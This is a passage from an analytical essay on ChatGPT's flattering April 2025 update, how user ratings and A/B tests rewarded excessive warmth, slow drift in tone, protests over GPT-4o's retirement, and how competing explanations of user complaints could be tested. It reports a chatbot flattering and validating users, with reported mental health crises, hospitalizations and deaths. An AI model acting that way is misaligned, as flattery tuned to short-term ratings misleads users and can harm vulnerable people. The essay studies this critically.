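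The example works better if people rating a single answer prefer it 3 points warmer than they want in the long run. The 90 percent would then rate answers as if they wanted an 8, and HH would easily win the trial. After the launch, they would find HH exactly 3 points too warm and say nothing, so complaints would come only from those who want a 2. This matches a guest's recollection on the OpenAI Podcast that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the flattery. The wider ridicule would need another cause, such as the screenshots.

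If this is right, the testers who spent hours with HH were judging how it behaved over long use, which the ratings didn't capture. That would support Willison's (2025) view that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of its automated evaluations and A/B tests.

But the trial users may also have liked HH for reasons other than its flattery. It had memory changes and fresher data, and people may put up with a little more flattery from a model that knows more. OpenAI tested all the changes together on a small number of users, so the result can't show which ones they liked.

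### When nobody complains

Even a default that pleased every user could be unsafe, because people can object only to harm they notice. If OpenAI made the model half a point warmer in each of ten updates and users gradually got used to the changes, its warmth would rise from 5 to 10 without ever being more than half a point from what they wanted. User pressure therefore works well against a sudden jump like HH but poorly against slow drift. Such drift may be a real risk, since the Times traced the friend-like ChatGPT of early 2025 to a series of updates.

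People can also like responses that don't serve them or those around them. In Cheng's experiments, people were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a chatbot that took their side, and that could hurt someone who had no part in the conversation.

The most serious harm came to light mainly through reporters and relatives. According to The Decoder's summary, the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Among hundreds of millions of users, cases like these are far too rare to change an average rating. OpenAI accepted part of this argument after the April update, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

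Even so, the company isn't necessarily right to overrule its users whenever it thinks it knows better. Some people say that a warm chatbot helped them through an illness or kept them alive, and OpenAI can't see enough of their lives to be sure they are wrong. Its own interests may also affect its judgment. Newton pointed out that people have little reason to trust a company to pick a model for them, since platforms tend to push users toward the cheapest option. A company could present a cost cut as a safety measure, and users with no say in the decision could hardly tell.

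Overruling users does the least harm when there is a fact to check. If a chatbot tells a dog groomer that she can't work eighteen hours a day, it withholds nothing she would want on reflection, and it can still be as warm as she likes. But if OpenAI made ChatGPT cold for everyone, it would take something away from many people who were never at risk.

OpenAI is also more likely to hear about too much caution than too much agreement, because users will complain when they lose a chatbot that was helping them but may well thank one that wrongly reassured them. User pressure alone is therefore likely to correct too much caution faster, except when people find the agreement funny.

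### What each reading predicts

The four readings make different predictions about three kinds of change.

| Reading | Silent change of tone | Announced removal of a model | New default, old model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users find a sound middle | Protest if the tone moves away from the middle | Protest if the replacement is further from the middle | Complaints until OpenAI adjusts the default |
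| Users punish safety | Protest if the model validates less, more use if it validates more | Protest if the old model validated more | Many people go back to the more validating model |
| Users hate imposed change | Protest in either direction, if people notice | Protest whatever the replacement is like, but less with long notice | Little protest |
| Two groups complain | Different people protest, depending on the direction | Only the old model's admirers protest | Each group picks its own model, and complaints fall |

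OpenAI expected HH to be a subtle change and said almost nothing about it beyond Altman's post on X. The update made ChatGPT more flattering and drew ridicule, which is evidence against the idea that users object only to safety measures, although the return visits in the trial fit that idea. The safety router of September 2025 also arrived almost silently and changed emotional conversations in the other direction, and users protested about that too. The other three readings are consistent with both reactions. Checking whether the same accounts complained both times would help to distinguish between them.

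The best test of how users react to an announced removal came in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other older models on the same day, with the same notice. The petitions were about GPT-4o, which suggests that users were not just objecting to losing an option, although the other models may have had too few regular users for a campaign. The protest also came mostly from GPT-4o's admirers, without the wider anger of August 2025, as one would expect if different groups complain about different things.

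OpenAI has kept an old model available alongside a new default several times. When GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, paying users could stay with GPT-5 for three months, and the mood on Reddit improved. This fits Newton's explanation, but GPT-5.1 was also warmer, so people who wanted more validation also had reason to be pleased.

A longer test began on 12 August 2025, when every paying user could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. If people wanted validation enough to choose a model for it, a large share should have gone back to GPT-4o. By January, the number using it on a given day was equivalent to at most 1.6 percent of consumer subscribers. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because most people stay with any default and OpenAI had moved GPT-4o to a submenu. A fairer test would ask new subscribers to choose between a warm model and a cool one, listed side by side, before either became their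 default.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has tested making ChatGPT's tone cooler for all users without announcing it, while keeping the same model names and menu. This would be the cleanest way to find out whether users miss validation when nothing else has changed. OpenAI could do it in an afternoon by rewriting the system prompt, and the public might learn of it only if users noticed.
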